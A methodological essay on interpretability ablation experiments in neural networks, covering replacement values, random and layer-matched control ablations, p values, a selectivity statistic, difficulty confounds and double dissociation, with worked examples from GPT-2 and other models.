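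Some of this repair happens without another head taking over. Transformers rescale their activations before computing the output, so when an ablation makes the total activation smaller, the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this. Zeroing can affect the scale especially strongly, so the replacement value influences how much compensation researchers see.

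*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small drop in performance can be misleading. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses three heads to write "Mary". Removing all three reduced its average margin for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the eight heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

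To find such backups, Gong and colleagues look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect once the main heads are gone than it does in the intact model. This method ranked the known backups well above other heads (0.94 on a scale where chance is 0.5). When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score was only 0.40. The response therefore depended on which heads were missing, not only on the amount of damage.

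Later components may compensate for a removal without doing anything new. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of a move and a later one always subtracts a third of that, for a net gain of 2. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of opposition in four language models judging whether statements were true. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed the main signal in rough proportion to its strength, including in the intact models. They had picked these components for their connection to words about truth and studied only one task, so the share may differ elsewhere.

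Components commonly seem to oppose each other in some way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions during normal operation in five of seven model families. This opposition also distorts tests in which researchers keep a few components and replace all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a model's prediction survived such a test in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were values from other inputs. The zeros had also silenced the components that oppose the prediction. When researchers instead removed the key components, the results for all three usual replacements agreed to within seven points.

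Ten heads may therefore perform all the look-ahead in the intact network without being necessary for it, because others take over once they are removed. A small drop after their removal is poor evidence that the intact network does not use them, though it is good evidence that the network can manage without them. To test whether it uses them, researchers can hold later components at their normal outputs or disable the likely backups as well. Disabling the backups removes more of the network, so the random ablation used for comparison needs to be larger too.

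### A rule for choosing and reporting replacements

Researchers should replace a component's output with at least two kinds of values that carry no information about the current input, normally its mean and its values on random inputs. Both should be drawn from a mixture of look-ahead and comparison decisions. Researchers can also use zero as a further replacement to compare with earlier work, provided they insert it before the network combines the head's output with that of other heads. The same rule applies to larger components, such as the state that a Sokoban network stores between steps.

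The claim should rest on the smallest drop among these replacements. They all delete the same information, so a larger drop under one of them must include other damage. Suppose zeroing the ten heads from the invented example lowers the success rate on look-ahead puzzles from 80% to 45%, using values from random inputs lowers it to 64%, and using means lowers it to 68%. The researchers can then attribute at most 12 points to the missing information, instead of the 35 lost by zeroing. Those 12 points may still be general loss, so the researchers also need to test the comparison decisions with the same replacements.

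| Drop with zeros | Drop with means | Drop with random inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | Later layers need the component's information about the input |
| Large | Small | Small | The zeros did the damage, or later layers need only the component's average level |
| Any | Small | Large | False information did the damage, or the mean preserved the information |
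| Small | Small | Small | The network does not use the component, or other components compensate |

Reports should give the drop for every replacement, on both kinds of decision, and state which inputs supplied the replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does part of this. Its main experiments use zeros, and an appendix repeats them with means. When the replacements give different results, researchers should also report how many outputs were malformed, because a network that can no longer produce a readable move has lost more than look-ahead.

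## Comparing with random ablations of the same size

Even if performance drops with every replacement value, the cause may still be that the network has fewer working components. In the invented chess example, replacing the outputs of ten heads with their means lowered the network's score on look-ahead puzzles by 12 points. To judge that figure, researchers need to know how much the score falls when they do the same to ten random heads.

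### From choosing the targets to a p value

The comparison is fair only if researchers choose the target heads on one set of cases and measure their effect on another. The heads with the largest measured effects rank highest partly because noise inflated their measurements. Suppose that none of 360 heads matters and that the noise in each measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. Removing each of the ten heads with the largest measured effects will still appear to lower performance by about 2.3 points on average. Random heads don't have this bias, because nobody picked them for their measured effect. Measuring the chosen heads on new cases removes the bias from their results too.

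The full procedure has five steps:

1. Split the look-ahead decisions at random into two halves, keeping edited versions of the same position together.
2. Choose the target components using only the first half.
3. Disable them and measure the harm on the second half.
4. Draw B random sets with the same number of components. Disable each set with the same kind of replacement value, and measure the harm on the second half.
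5. Count the random sets that do at least as much harm as the targets. If there are k of them, compute

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The formula treats the target set as one more draw. If the targets were no different from a random set, they would be equally likely to rank anywhere among all B + 1 sets, so p would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Without the added 1, targets that did more harm than every random set would get p = 0, which no finite number of draws can justify. In the chess example, if the network lost 12 points or more in 4 of 999 random ablations, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005.

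The p value doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a report should also give the loss from the targets and the range of losses from the random sets. If researchers try ten unrelated target sets and report only the best, they have about a 40% chance of getting at least one p value below 0.05 by luck. They can avoid this by choosing one set before they look at the second half.

### Why five random sets are too few

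The number of random sets limits how small the p value can be, however large the effect.

| Random sets (B) | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Testing more puzzles doesn't change this limit. It measures the harm from each set more precisely, but five sets are still a very small sample of the possible sets. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore about 481 million possible sets of five heads.

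In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) studied why language models make the same mistakes as people in everyday reasoning. They compared disabling heads that respond to the particular objects in a problem, heads that respond to its abstract structure, and five random sets for each number of heads. Disabling the object-sensitive heads reduced the model's agreement with people more than disabling random heads did, while disabling the structure-sensitive heads reduced it less. For any one number of heads, a ranking against five random sets couldn't give a p value below 0.17. A regression that pooled all the numbers of heads gave much stronger statistics, but the pooled tests overlap because the ten highest-ranked heads include the five highest-ranked. The better evidence is that the pattern also held across the combined results from 15 models.

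A small sample is especially misleading when a few components are critical, because most random sets then do little damage while a few do severe damage. If 5% of sets do severe damage, a sample of five sets will include none of them 77% of the time. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six random layers from a small language model did more damage on average than removing six chosen ones, but the results varied widely over five trials because some random sets included critical early layers.

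Sometimes there are very few control sets to draw. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied heads that connect an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". In their smallest model, with 14 million parameters, both target heads were in a layer with only four heads. The other two heads in that layer were the only possible control pair, so a ranking could not give a p value below 0.5. Removing the target heads did clearly more harm than removing the control pair at checkpoints throughout training, but all these checkpoints come from one training run and involve the same four heads.

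In a model with 410 million parameters, Rivière and Trott compared disabling six target heads with disabling six control heads, one from the same layer as each target. The difference was tiny on average and absent in the layer that performed best. Nearly a million layer-matched sets of six were available, so the target set could have been properly ranked against them. They also picked controls that scored low on their own disambiguation index, rather than picking at random. That choice makes a larger effect from the targets more likely, so the tiny difference is fairly good evidence that these six heads were not unusually important.

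### What to match besides number

A random ablation of the same size matches the targeted one only in the number of components removed. If the targeted components also differ from typical ones in position or individual size, those differences may explain a larger loss.

Layer is usually the most important property to match. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) added noise to one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a 40-layer model that takes in images and text. Averaged over many noise settings, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) set weights to zero in five small language models and found that damage in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect on the text.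 If the targets are in early layers and the random components are spread evenly across layers, removing the targets will probably do more harm, whatever their function. A layer-matched random ablation prevents this by removing the same number of components from each layer as the target ablation does.

The control ablations should also remove the same type of component and as many parameters as the targeted ablation. In one of the models that Roll and colleagues tested, the matrices that compute the "keys" used in attention contained 3.8 million weights across the first 13 layers. The "gate" matrices in the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, contained 103.5 million. Both groups have one matrix per layer, so matching ablations by the number of matrices would treat the two groups as the same size, although the gate matrices contain about 27 times as many weights.

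Even components of the same type can differ greatly in how much they add to the network's activations. For a component with activation a(x) and replacement value v, the size of the change that an ablation makes is

size = √E[ ‖a(x) − v‖² ]

The size of a mean ablation is the typical size of the deviation δ(x), the part of the activation that varies with the input. Researchers can draw many random sets of components and keep those whose total size is within, say, 10% of the target's. For attention heads, they should measure the size after the output projection, which converts the head's output into the form that later layers receive.

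Disabling the same number of attention heads can have very different effects depending on which heads are chosen. In Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, disabling a chosen set of heads changed the output scores 23 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads (Kendiukhov, 2026, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*). This figure measures the change in the output, not in the heads' own activations, but a gap that large is a good reason to check both.

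Each additional property to match leaves fewer random sets to draw from, and a target set may have no close match. Researchers should then say so and report the comparisons they could make. Matching on activation size also makes the test stricter. Components may have large activations because they carry a lot of information about later steps, so a target set may support look-ahead even if removing it has no more effect than removing a random set with equally large activations.

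### The GPT-2 study

Huang applied most of this procedure to GPT-2 small, and found first that the code for disabling a head can disable something else. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer produces its own list of numbers. The layer joins the lists end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes the heads together. As a miniature example, take two heads that each produce one number, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, and a projection that computes their sum and their difference:

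(o₁, o₂) = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂) = (5, −1)

Setting h₁ to zero before the projection removes the first head, so the layer outputs (3, −3). Setting o₁ to zero after the projection gives (0, −1). This deletes the second head's contribution to o₁ but leaves the first head's contribution to o₂ in place, so it does not disable either head.

Huang found the second version in existing code. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The same mismatch appeared in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads. A random control may not expose this error, because the random sets are removed using the same faulty code. Huang guarded against it by checking, before the experiment, that the correct version set only the requested head's numbers to zero.

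The main task gave the model four common words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 of these sequences and used half to pick the five heads whose removal did the most harm. Huang then used a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, to test whether those heads mattered specifically for copying.

GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of the sums. Accuracy on the sums could not fall any further, so no ablation could have appeared to harm arithmetic, and any head that affected copying would have looked specific to it. Accuracy near 100% can also fail to show damage, because if the right word's probability falls from 90% to 50%, it usually remains the most likely word. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can still change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 for copying, equivalent to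 a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 for arithmetic, equivalent to less than 0.1%.

Huang compared ablating the five chosen heads with ablating 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 layer-matched sets, using 100 copying sequences that were not used to select the heads. Ablating the chosen heads raised the loss by 0.412, which is equivalent to cutting the right word's probability by about a third.

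| Heads | Average loss in log-probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

No draw of either kind reached 0.412, so p = 1/1,001 (about 0.001) for both comparisons. The layer-matched average is somewhat higher than the plain random one, as expected, since four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, but layer explains only a small part of the effect. The choice of heads was also stable. The ranking of all 144 heads on the first half of the data correlated at 0.974 with the ranking on the second half, although Huang tried only one split.

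These figures come from heads disabled one at a time. Huang measured each of the 144 heads once and then averaged five of those measurements for each set, so thousands of draws took almost no extra computation. These averages don't measure the effect of disabling all five heads together, which could be much larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects because other heads can compensate for some losses. A claim about ten heads acting as a group requires disabling each random group as a whole, which takes one run per draw.

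The evidence that the five heads mattered specifically for copying was much weaker. Disabling them hurt copying more than arithmetic by 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). By subtraction, disabling them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying. Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. Disabling the chosen heads still hurt copying far more than disabling random ones, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

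In DistilGPT2, disabling one of the five chosen heads reduced copying performance by 0.586, compared with 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. This drop was 0.492 larger than the drop on arithmetic, and no random set showed so large a difference (p = 0.001). These heads therefore look much more specialised for copying than GPT-2's.

Arithmetic is a poor comparison task for both models, though, because neither could add. The log-probability of the right sum can still change, but it reflects how the model guesses at numbers rather than an ability that an ablation could damage. General damage might reduce copying and leave those guesses nearly unchanged. The result for DistilGPT2 would be more convincing with a second task that the model performs about as well as copying.

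### Three studies in which the control changed the conclusion

Roll and colleagues used random controls to rule out the number of missing weights as an explanation for the damage. Setting all the key matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to zero shrank its answers to about a tenth of their normal length, while zeroing the same number of random weights left their length unchanged. Removing the gate matrices reduced the output to strings of punctuation, while removing the same number of random weights, 103.5 million, made answers somewhat longer.

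Roll and colleagues drew only three random sets, so ranking the targeted ablation against them could not give a p value below 0.25. But the gap for the key matrices was more than 20 times the standard deviation between the random sets. Sets of several million scattered weights also tend to differ less from one another than sets of five heads do, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The type of removal may still explain part of the gap. Emptying a whole matrix stops one operation completely, while removing scattered weights may leave every operation partly working. A stricter control would empty other whole matrices of the same size. The result also depended on the measure. On a checklist of language symptoms, such as repetition and unclear meaning, 80% of answers showed at least one symptom without the key matrices, compared with 83% with random weights missing. By that figure alone,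 the targeted ablation would have seemed no more harmful than a random one.

In the picture-naming study, a control undermined the idea that the choice of units mattered. Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce the naming errors of 278 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke. They added noise to one layer of LLaVA at a time, varying the layer, the number of its 5,120 units affected, and the amount of noise. For each patient, they looked for a setting at which the model's mix of correct answers and errors resembled the patient's. With randomly chosen units, they matched 59.4% of patients on at least six of seven response categories. When they restricted the noise to the units that responded most selectively during naming, they matched 58.3%.

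If Yang and colleagues had tested only the selected units, readers could have mistaken the 58.3% for evidence that the model relies on those units for naming. But the random control does not prove that all units are interchangeable. When noise affects 80% of a layer, a random choice includes 80% of the selected units on average, and at 100% the two conditions are identical. The researchers also searched thousands of settings for each patient, so a different setting could make up for less suitable units. Comparing a small number of selected and random units at one fixed setting would be a stricter test of whether the selected ones are special.

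In Geneformer, the gene-activity model, randomly chosen attention heads mattered more than those suspected of having learned gene regulation. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of genes known to regulate other genes. If the top heads had learned regulation, disabling them should make it harder to predict which genes change when experimenters suppress a particular gene. The score is the chance of ranking a gene that changes above one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

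The intact model scored 0.704. Disabling the top 50 heads lowered the score to 0.701, a difference that could be noise, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Disabling the feed-forward parts in layers 13 to 15 left the score at 0.704. Kendiukhov concluded that the supposedly regulatory heads are less important than random ones for this task.

That conclusion may depend on a difference in layer. The intact score of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov reports for predictions based on the attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests used the same predictions, disabling anything later in the network could not have changed them. This would explain why disabling all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score unchanged. The attention that best matches the database is concentrated in late layers, whereas the random heads come from the whole network, including early ones that can affect layer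 13. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether the regulatory heads are unimportant or the test could not detect their effect.

### Unusual importance without a role in look-ahead

If removing the target components does more harm than removing almost any matched random set, the targets are unusually important for the decisions tested. This doesn't show that they look ahead, because a component that every task needs, such as one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, would probably pass the same test.

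In the extreme case, the ablation removes a single weight. Some language models contain "super weights", individual weights that ruin the model's output if set to zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that weights previously identified by Yu and colleagues are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two open language models. Suppose researchers suspected that one of these weights supported look-ahead and compared the effect of removing it with that of removing each of 9,999 random weights from the same matrix. The controls would match it in number, layer and type. If none of them did as much harm, the p value would be 1/10,000. The researchers would get the same p value if they tested the weight on spelling or simple sums, because a model that can't produce sensible text fails at those too.

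Matching on weight size would not solve the problem. Setting the largest weights to zero did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it, even though Qwen's largest weights are bigger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 against 0.83). *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* attributes the effect to unusually large activations that differ between model families, so Qwen and Gemma may have critical weights that a search by size would miss. Matching on activation size would be a better control, but a weight that produces extreme activations may have no comparable weight to match it with.

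If the targets fail the comparison, the size of the drop is no evidence for the particular heads the researchers chose, but those heads may still have a role in look-ahead. If 90 of a chess network's 360 heads carried information about later moves, ten random heads would include two or three of them on average. The random sets would then damage look-ahead too, and ten real look-ahead heads might not stand out. Other heads may also compensate for the loss of the targets.

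If disabling the ten heads in the chess example did more harm than disabling 995 of 999 layer-matched sets, the researchers could rule out the number of heads removed as the explanation. To learn whether the heads support look-ahead or something that every decision needs, they would have to disable the same heads on comparison decisions and compare the result with a damage-matched ablation. This is a random ablation large enough to harm the comparison decisions as much as disabling the ten heads does.

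## Measuring whether the loss is selective

To compare the ten heads' effects on look-ahead and comparison decisions, researchers can calculate one number, the selectivity S.

### The selectivity statistic

The calculation starts from the log odds of the correct action, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives it. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 80% has log odds of 1.39. Let L be the average fall in log odds after an ablation. Then

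S = (L_target − L_random on look-ahead decisions) − (L_target − L_random on comparison decisions)

L_random is the average loss over many random ablations of the same size. In an invented example, the losses are:

| Ablation | Look-ahead decisions | Comparison decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten target heads | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Ten random heads, on average | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 1.7 | 0.1 |

S is therefore 1.7 − 0.1 = 1.6. Compared with removing random heads, removing the target heads cut the odds of the correct action by a further factor of about 5.5 (e^1.7) on look-ahead decisions and 1.1 (e^0.1) on comparison decisions.

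If disabling the targets had also caused a loss of 1.8 on comparison decisions, S would be only 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1. The harm to look-ahead decisions would be just as large, but the heads would probably be involved in every decision. Huang used the same kind of test to check whether GPT-2's copying heads mattered less for arithmetic, and found weak evidence of selectivity.

### How the choice of scale can mislead

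Equal damage can look selective when it is measured in percentage points. Suppose an ablation lowers the log odds by 1.0 in every case. A look-ahead case at 73% falls to 50%, while a comparison case at 95% falls to 87%. The network seems to have lost about three times as much on the look-ahead case. Dividing each drop by its starting value makes the difference larger, at 32% versus 8%.

Log odds have the opposite weakness near 100%, where tiny differences in probability become large differences in log odds. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, to remove half the weights of a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column below gives their accuracies as log odds.

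| Test | Before pruning | After pruning | Fall in points | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 65.6% | 23.3% | 42.3 | 1.84 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 79.8% | 71.6% | 8.2 | 0.45 |
| Temporal Sequences (reasoning about time) | 99.9% | 97.6% | 2.3 | 3.20 |

Accuracy fell most in percentage points on AIME, the mathematics test, but most in log odds on Temporal Sequences, the easiest test. If the model had scored 99.5% on Temporal Sequences before pruning instead of 99.9%, the fall in log odds there would have been 1.6, less than on AIME. Researchers should therefore use the probability the network gives to the correct action in each case, not the share of cases solved. They should also check that S stays similar when they leave out cases that the intact network solves with near certainty.

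A network that guesses between two options has log odds of 0, so guessing limits how far the log odds can fall. A case that starts at 73% can lose only about 1.0 before the network is guessing, while a case that starts at 95% can lose 2.9. If the comparison decisions start higher, an ablation that destroyed the whole network would appear to harm them selectively.

A floor can also make a lost ability appear to have survived. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B kept 25% of its original accuracy on each of two open-answer mathematics tests after half its weights were pruned with a method called Wanda. It kept 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, but its accuracy there after pruning was 23.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU, a general knowledge test also with four options, the model kept 66% of its accuracy but only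 43% of its margin above guessing.

Even away from floors and ceilings, comparing drops in log odds is fair only if general damage lowers the log odds by the same amount in every case. Damage might instead halve the difference between the scores of the right and wrong moves. With two options, that difference equals the log odds, so the 95% case would lose 1.47 and the 73% case only 0.50, and general damage would seem selective for the easy case. Random ablations can show how general damage behaves in a given network, but only if they do about as much damage as the target ablation.

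In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) disabled one part of a language model at a time and tested whether this did more harm to recognising the correct form of a word or to producing it. In GPT-2, the largest loss in production was more than 100 times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of putting the two losses on a common scale, but each index mostly tracked total damage, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97, and identified the most damaging ablations as selective.

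Ranking the losses removed this correlation. However, the difference between two ranks cannot exceed 1.00, and chance alone produced differences of up to 0.96 among several hundred ablations. No ablation could be clearly distinguished from chance, so Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the index.

### Uncertainty about cases and about components

S depends on which cases researchers test and which random sets they draw. To estimate the uncertainty from the cases, they can resample their test cases with replacement many times and recalculate S each time. The middle 95% of these values forms a 95% confidence interval. They should resample look-ahead and comparison decisions separately, but keep each position paired with its edited version.

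This interval shows whether S would stay above zero on similar cases. It does not show whether the target heads are unusual, because many random sets might also have a selectivity above zero. Saldaña Ulloa found that resampling the cases flagged ordinary components for this reason. To compare the targets with random sets, researchers can calculate one difference for every set:

D = loss on look-ahead decisions − loss on comparison decisions

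In the invented example, D is 1.7 for the targets and averages 0.1 for the random sets, so the difference, S, is 1.6. Suppose the interval for S runs from 1.1 to 2.1, but 80 of 999 random sets have a D of at least 1.7. Then p = 81/1,000 = 0.081. The loss is clearly selective on cases like these, but removing about one random set in twelve causes a loss at least as selective.

The two losses need to be compared directly because testing each one separately doesn't show whether they differ. If the loss is 0.5 on look-ahead decisions (interval 0.1 to 0.9) and 0.4 on comparison decisions (interval −0.1 to 0.9), only the look-ahead loss differs significantly from zero, even though the two losses are almost the same.

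### Hard cases tend to fail first

The main threat to S is that look-ahead decisions are usually harder, and general damage may affect hard cases first, as Wang and Bagci found for short answers. Research on compression, which reduces a network's size or the computation it needs, offers more evidence because most compression methods damage a network without targeting one ability.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared unpruned image classifiers with others pruned by removing up to 90% of their weights, training 30 networks of each kind. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the networks' most common answer for about a tenth of the test images. The unpruned networks classified 39.8% of a sample of these images correctly, compared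 with 76.8% of all images. People who inspected a sample said that 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others.

This is good evidence that the loss was uneven, but weaker evidence about ablation, because Hooker's team removed the weights gradually during training and the networks could adapt. Some ambiguous images would also change labels between any two groups of networks, so selecting images whose labels changed favours hard ones even if pruning affects all images equally.

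In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) pruned trained language models and varied the difficulty of a single task. In one test, Vicuna-7B answered multiple-choice questions after seeing between zero and five worked examples. With five examples, removing up to 14% of its weights, smallest first, did not lower accuracy. With no examples, the same pruning did. The relative loss in accuracy also grew with the number of answer options.

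Measuring the loss relative to the original accuracy may explain part of the result for answer options. If pruning reduces a model to guessing, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 50% with two options is a relative loss of 29%, while a fall from 50% to 25% with four options is a relative loss of 50%. The test with worked examples does not have this problem, because the number of options stays the same. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, another common form of compression, did not harm hard tasks first as consistently as pruning did, so difficulty does not determine the order of failure under every kind of damage.

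General pruning can look like a selective loss of reasoning. After Wanda pruning, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but 40% on reasoning tests, even though Wanda chooses weights by a general measure of importance and does not target reasoning. If researchers had removed the same weights because they thought those weights supported reasoning, they could have mistaken these scores for confirmation.

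Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite from their own compressed models, that losing weights harms knowledge more than reasoning. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement, since an ability may seem more fragile only because its test is harder. Von Rad and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a damaged model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. Zhang's team used questions that require several remembered facts and offer no options. Even before pruning, their 70-billion-parameter model answered only 13.3% of these exactly right.

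Tasks with many steps also give general damage more chances to cause a failure. If damage lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 90%, the chance of getting ten independent steps right falls from 90% to 35%. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, removed 20% of the weights in a reasoning model's layers. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on AIME, 3.1 on the somewhat easier MATH-500 and 1.9 on school word problems. On problems it could no longer solve, the pruned model often wrote at length without finishing a correct solution. Many small errors could cause a failure like this, though it could look like a loss of planning.

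An extreme case comes from a small network that finds routes through mazes. Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, removed a quarter of its structure. The share of mazes it solved completely fell from 86.8% to zero, while the share of individual squares it labelled correctly fell only from 99.5% to 86.4%. The first score suggests that the network lost route-finding entirely, and the second suggests moderate damage. Neither shows whether the loss is selective, because one wrong square is enough to fail a maze, and a network that copied the maze without marking any route would still get most squares right. Scoring one decision at a time, with the correct earlier steps supplied, keeps errors from compounding.

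### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Pairing look-ahead decisions with comparison decisions in which the intact network is equally confident removes the most obvious difference in difficulty, but one decision may still be more fragile than the other. If the network gives the right move a probability of 80%, one rival move may have the remaining 20% or twenty weak rivals may share it, and damage may affect these cases differently. Researchers can check the pairing with random ablations of several sizes. If these lower performance on both groups by the same amount at every size, the groups are well matched.

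If it does not, the random ablations still show how much harm to expect. Suppose researchers disable more and more random heads in the invented network and get these losses:

| Random heads disabled | Loss on comparison decisions | Loss on look-ahead decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Disabling the ten target heads caused a loss of 0.3 on comparison decisions and 2.0 on look-ahead decisions. By interpolation, disabling about 13 random heads would cause the same loss on comparison decisions but a loss of only about 0.5 on look-ahead decisions. The selective loss is the difference between 2.0 and 0.5, or about 1.5, which is close to S.

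Now suppose that disabling ten different heads does damage of 2.0 to look-ahead decisions and 1.2 to comparison decisions. Disabling 40 random heads does the same damage to comparison decisions and slightly more, 2.1, to look-ahead decisions, so the damage from the ten targeted heads is not selective. S is still (2.0 − 0.3) − (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.7, which looks like moderate selectivity only because S compares severe damage from the targeted heads with mild damage from ten random heads.

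The 40 random heads are a damage-matched ablation. To test a target set against many such ablations, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Split the comparison decisions into two halves.
2. Measure the harm from the target ablation on the first half.
3. Disable other components in random order until the harm on the first half is the same.
4. Measure the loss on the look-ahead decisions, and check on the second half that the damage still matches.
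5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random orders, and rank the target ablation's loss on look-ahead decisions among the results to get a p value, as with size-matched sets.

The second half is necessary because step 3 stops as soon as the measured harm is large enough. It will stop too early for sets whose harm happens to look large on the first half, and their true harm will be smaller than measured.

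Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used a similar calibration to compare models of different sizes. They disabled attention heads that help a model complete a sentence with the right name. The ten most important heads contributed different amounts in each model, so disabling ten in every model would have made the comparison unfair. For some tests, they used 1,000 prompts to choose how many heads to disable in each model, so that every model lost a similar contribution, and then measured the effects on 2,000 new prompts.

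Their results also show why researchers must say where they measure the damage. Removing heads that together added 0.5 to the right name's lead lowered the final lead by about 0.38 in a 12-billion-parameter model. In a 410-million-parameter model, the final lead rose by about 0.05, because other components more than made up for the loss. A test of look-ahead should measure the harm to the network's final choices on comparison decisions.

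Comparing networks with equal overall accuracy can reverse a conclusion about which method does more selective damage. Hooker and colleagues wrote that rounding weights affects image classes more evenly than pruning does. After rounding to 8-bit integers, 119 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had changed significantly relative to overall accuracy, compared with 637 after 90% pruning. But the heavily pruned networks had also lost more overall accuracy. Networks with 30% of their weights pruned had the same accuracy as the rounded ones, 76.46%, and only 68 of their classes had changed significantly.

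Damage matching can also understate the selective loss, because a large random ablation will probably remove some components that support look-ahead, even if researchers exclude the targets from the draw. Different kinds of damage may also follow different curves, so a result is stronger if it holds against another kind of damage, such as noise added to many heads.

If the target ablation hardly harms comparison decisions, a damage-matched ablation removes almost nothing and is a weak test. Researchers can then match the harm to look-ahead decisions instead. In the table, removing about 38 random heads would harm look-ahead decisions by 2.0, as much as removing the original ten targets does. It would also harm comparison decisions by 1.1, while removing the targets harms them by only 0.3.

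### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists also faced the difficulty confound when studying brain damage. If damage to one brain area harms the ability to tell objects apart by sight but not by touch, the visual task may just be harder. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued for also finding damage elsewhere that harms touch to a comparable degree but not sight. He named this pattern a double dissociation.

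Some people with brain injuries can no longer read but can still write, while others can read but no longer write, as Saldaña Ulloa recounts. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice explained why both patterns are needed as evidence that two tasks use different resources. If the tasks draw on the same resource and one needs more of it, any shortage will affect the more demanding task first. A shortage can therefore explain one of the patterns, but not both.

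Applied to look-ahead, the strongest result would resemble this invented one:

| Ablation | Loss on look-ahead decisions | Loss on comparison decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.5 |

A harms look-ahead decisions more than B does, and B harms comparison decisions more than A does. Each of these differences is within one kind of decision, so switching from log odds to percentage points cannot reverse it. Different amounts of general damage cannot explain both results either, because if A simply did more damage than B, it would harm both kinds of decision at least as much as B does.

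A weaker pattern can look like a double dissociation. Suppose ablation A causes a deficit of 1.5 on look-ahead decisions and 0.8 on comparison decisions, while ablation B causes deficits of 2.0 and 2.6. Each ablation harms a different kind of decision more, but B harms both kinds more than A does. General damage, mild in A and severe in B, could produce these numbers if look-ahead decisions fail first and then reach the level of guessing, while comparison decisions keep getting worse. Teuber's condition that the deficits be comparable in severity helps rule this out.

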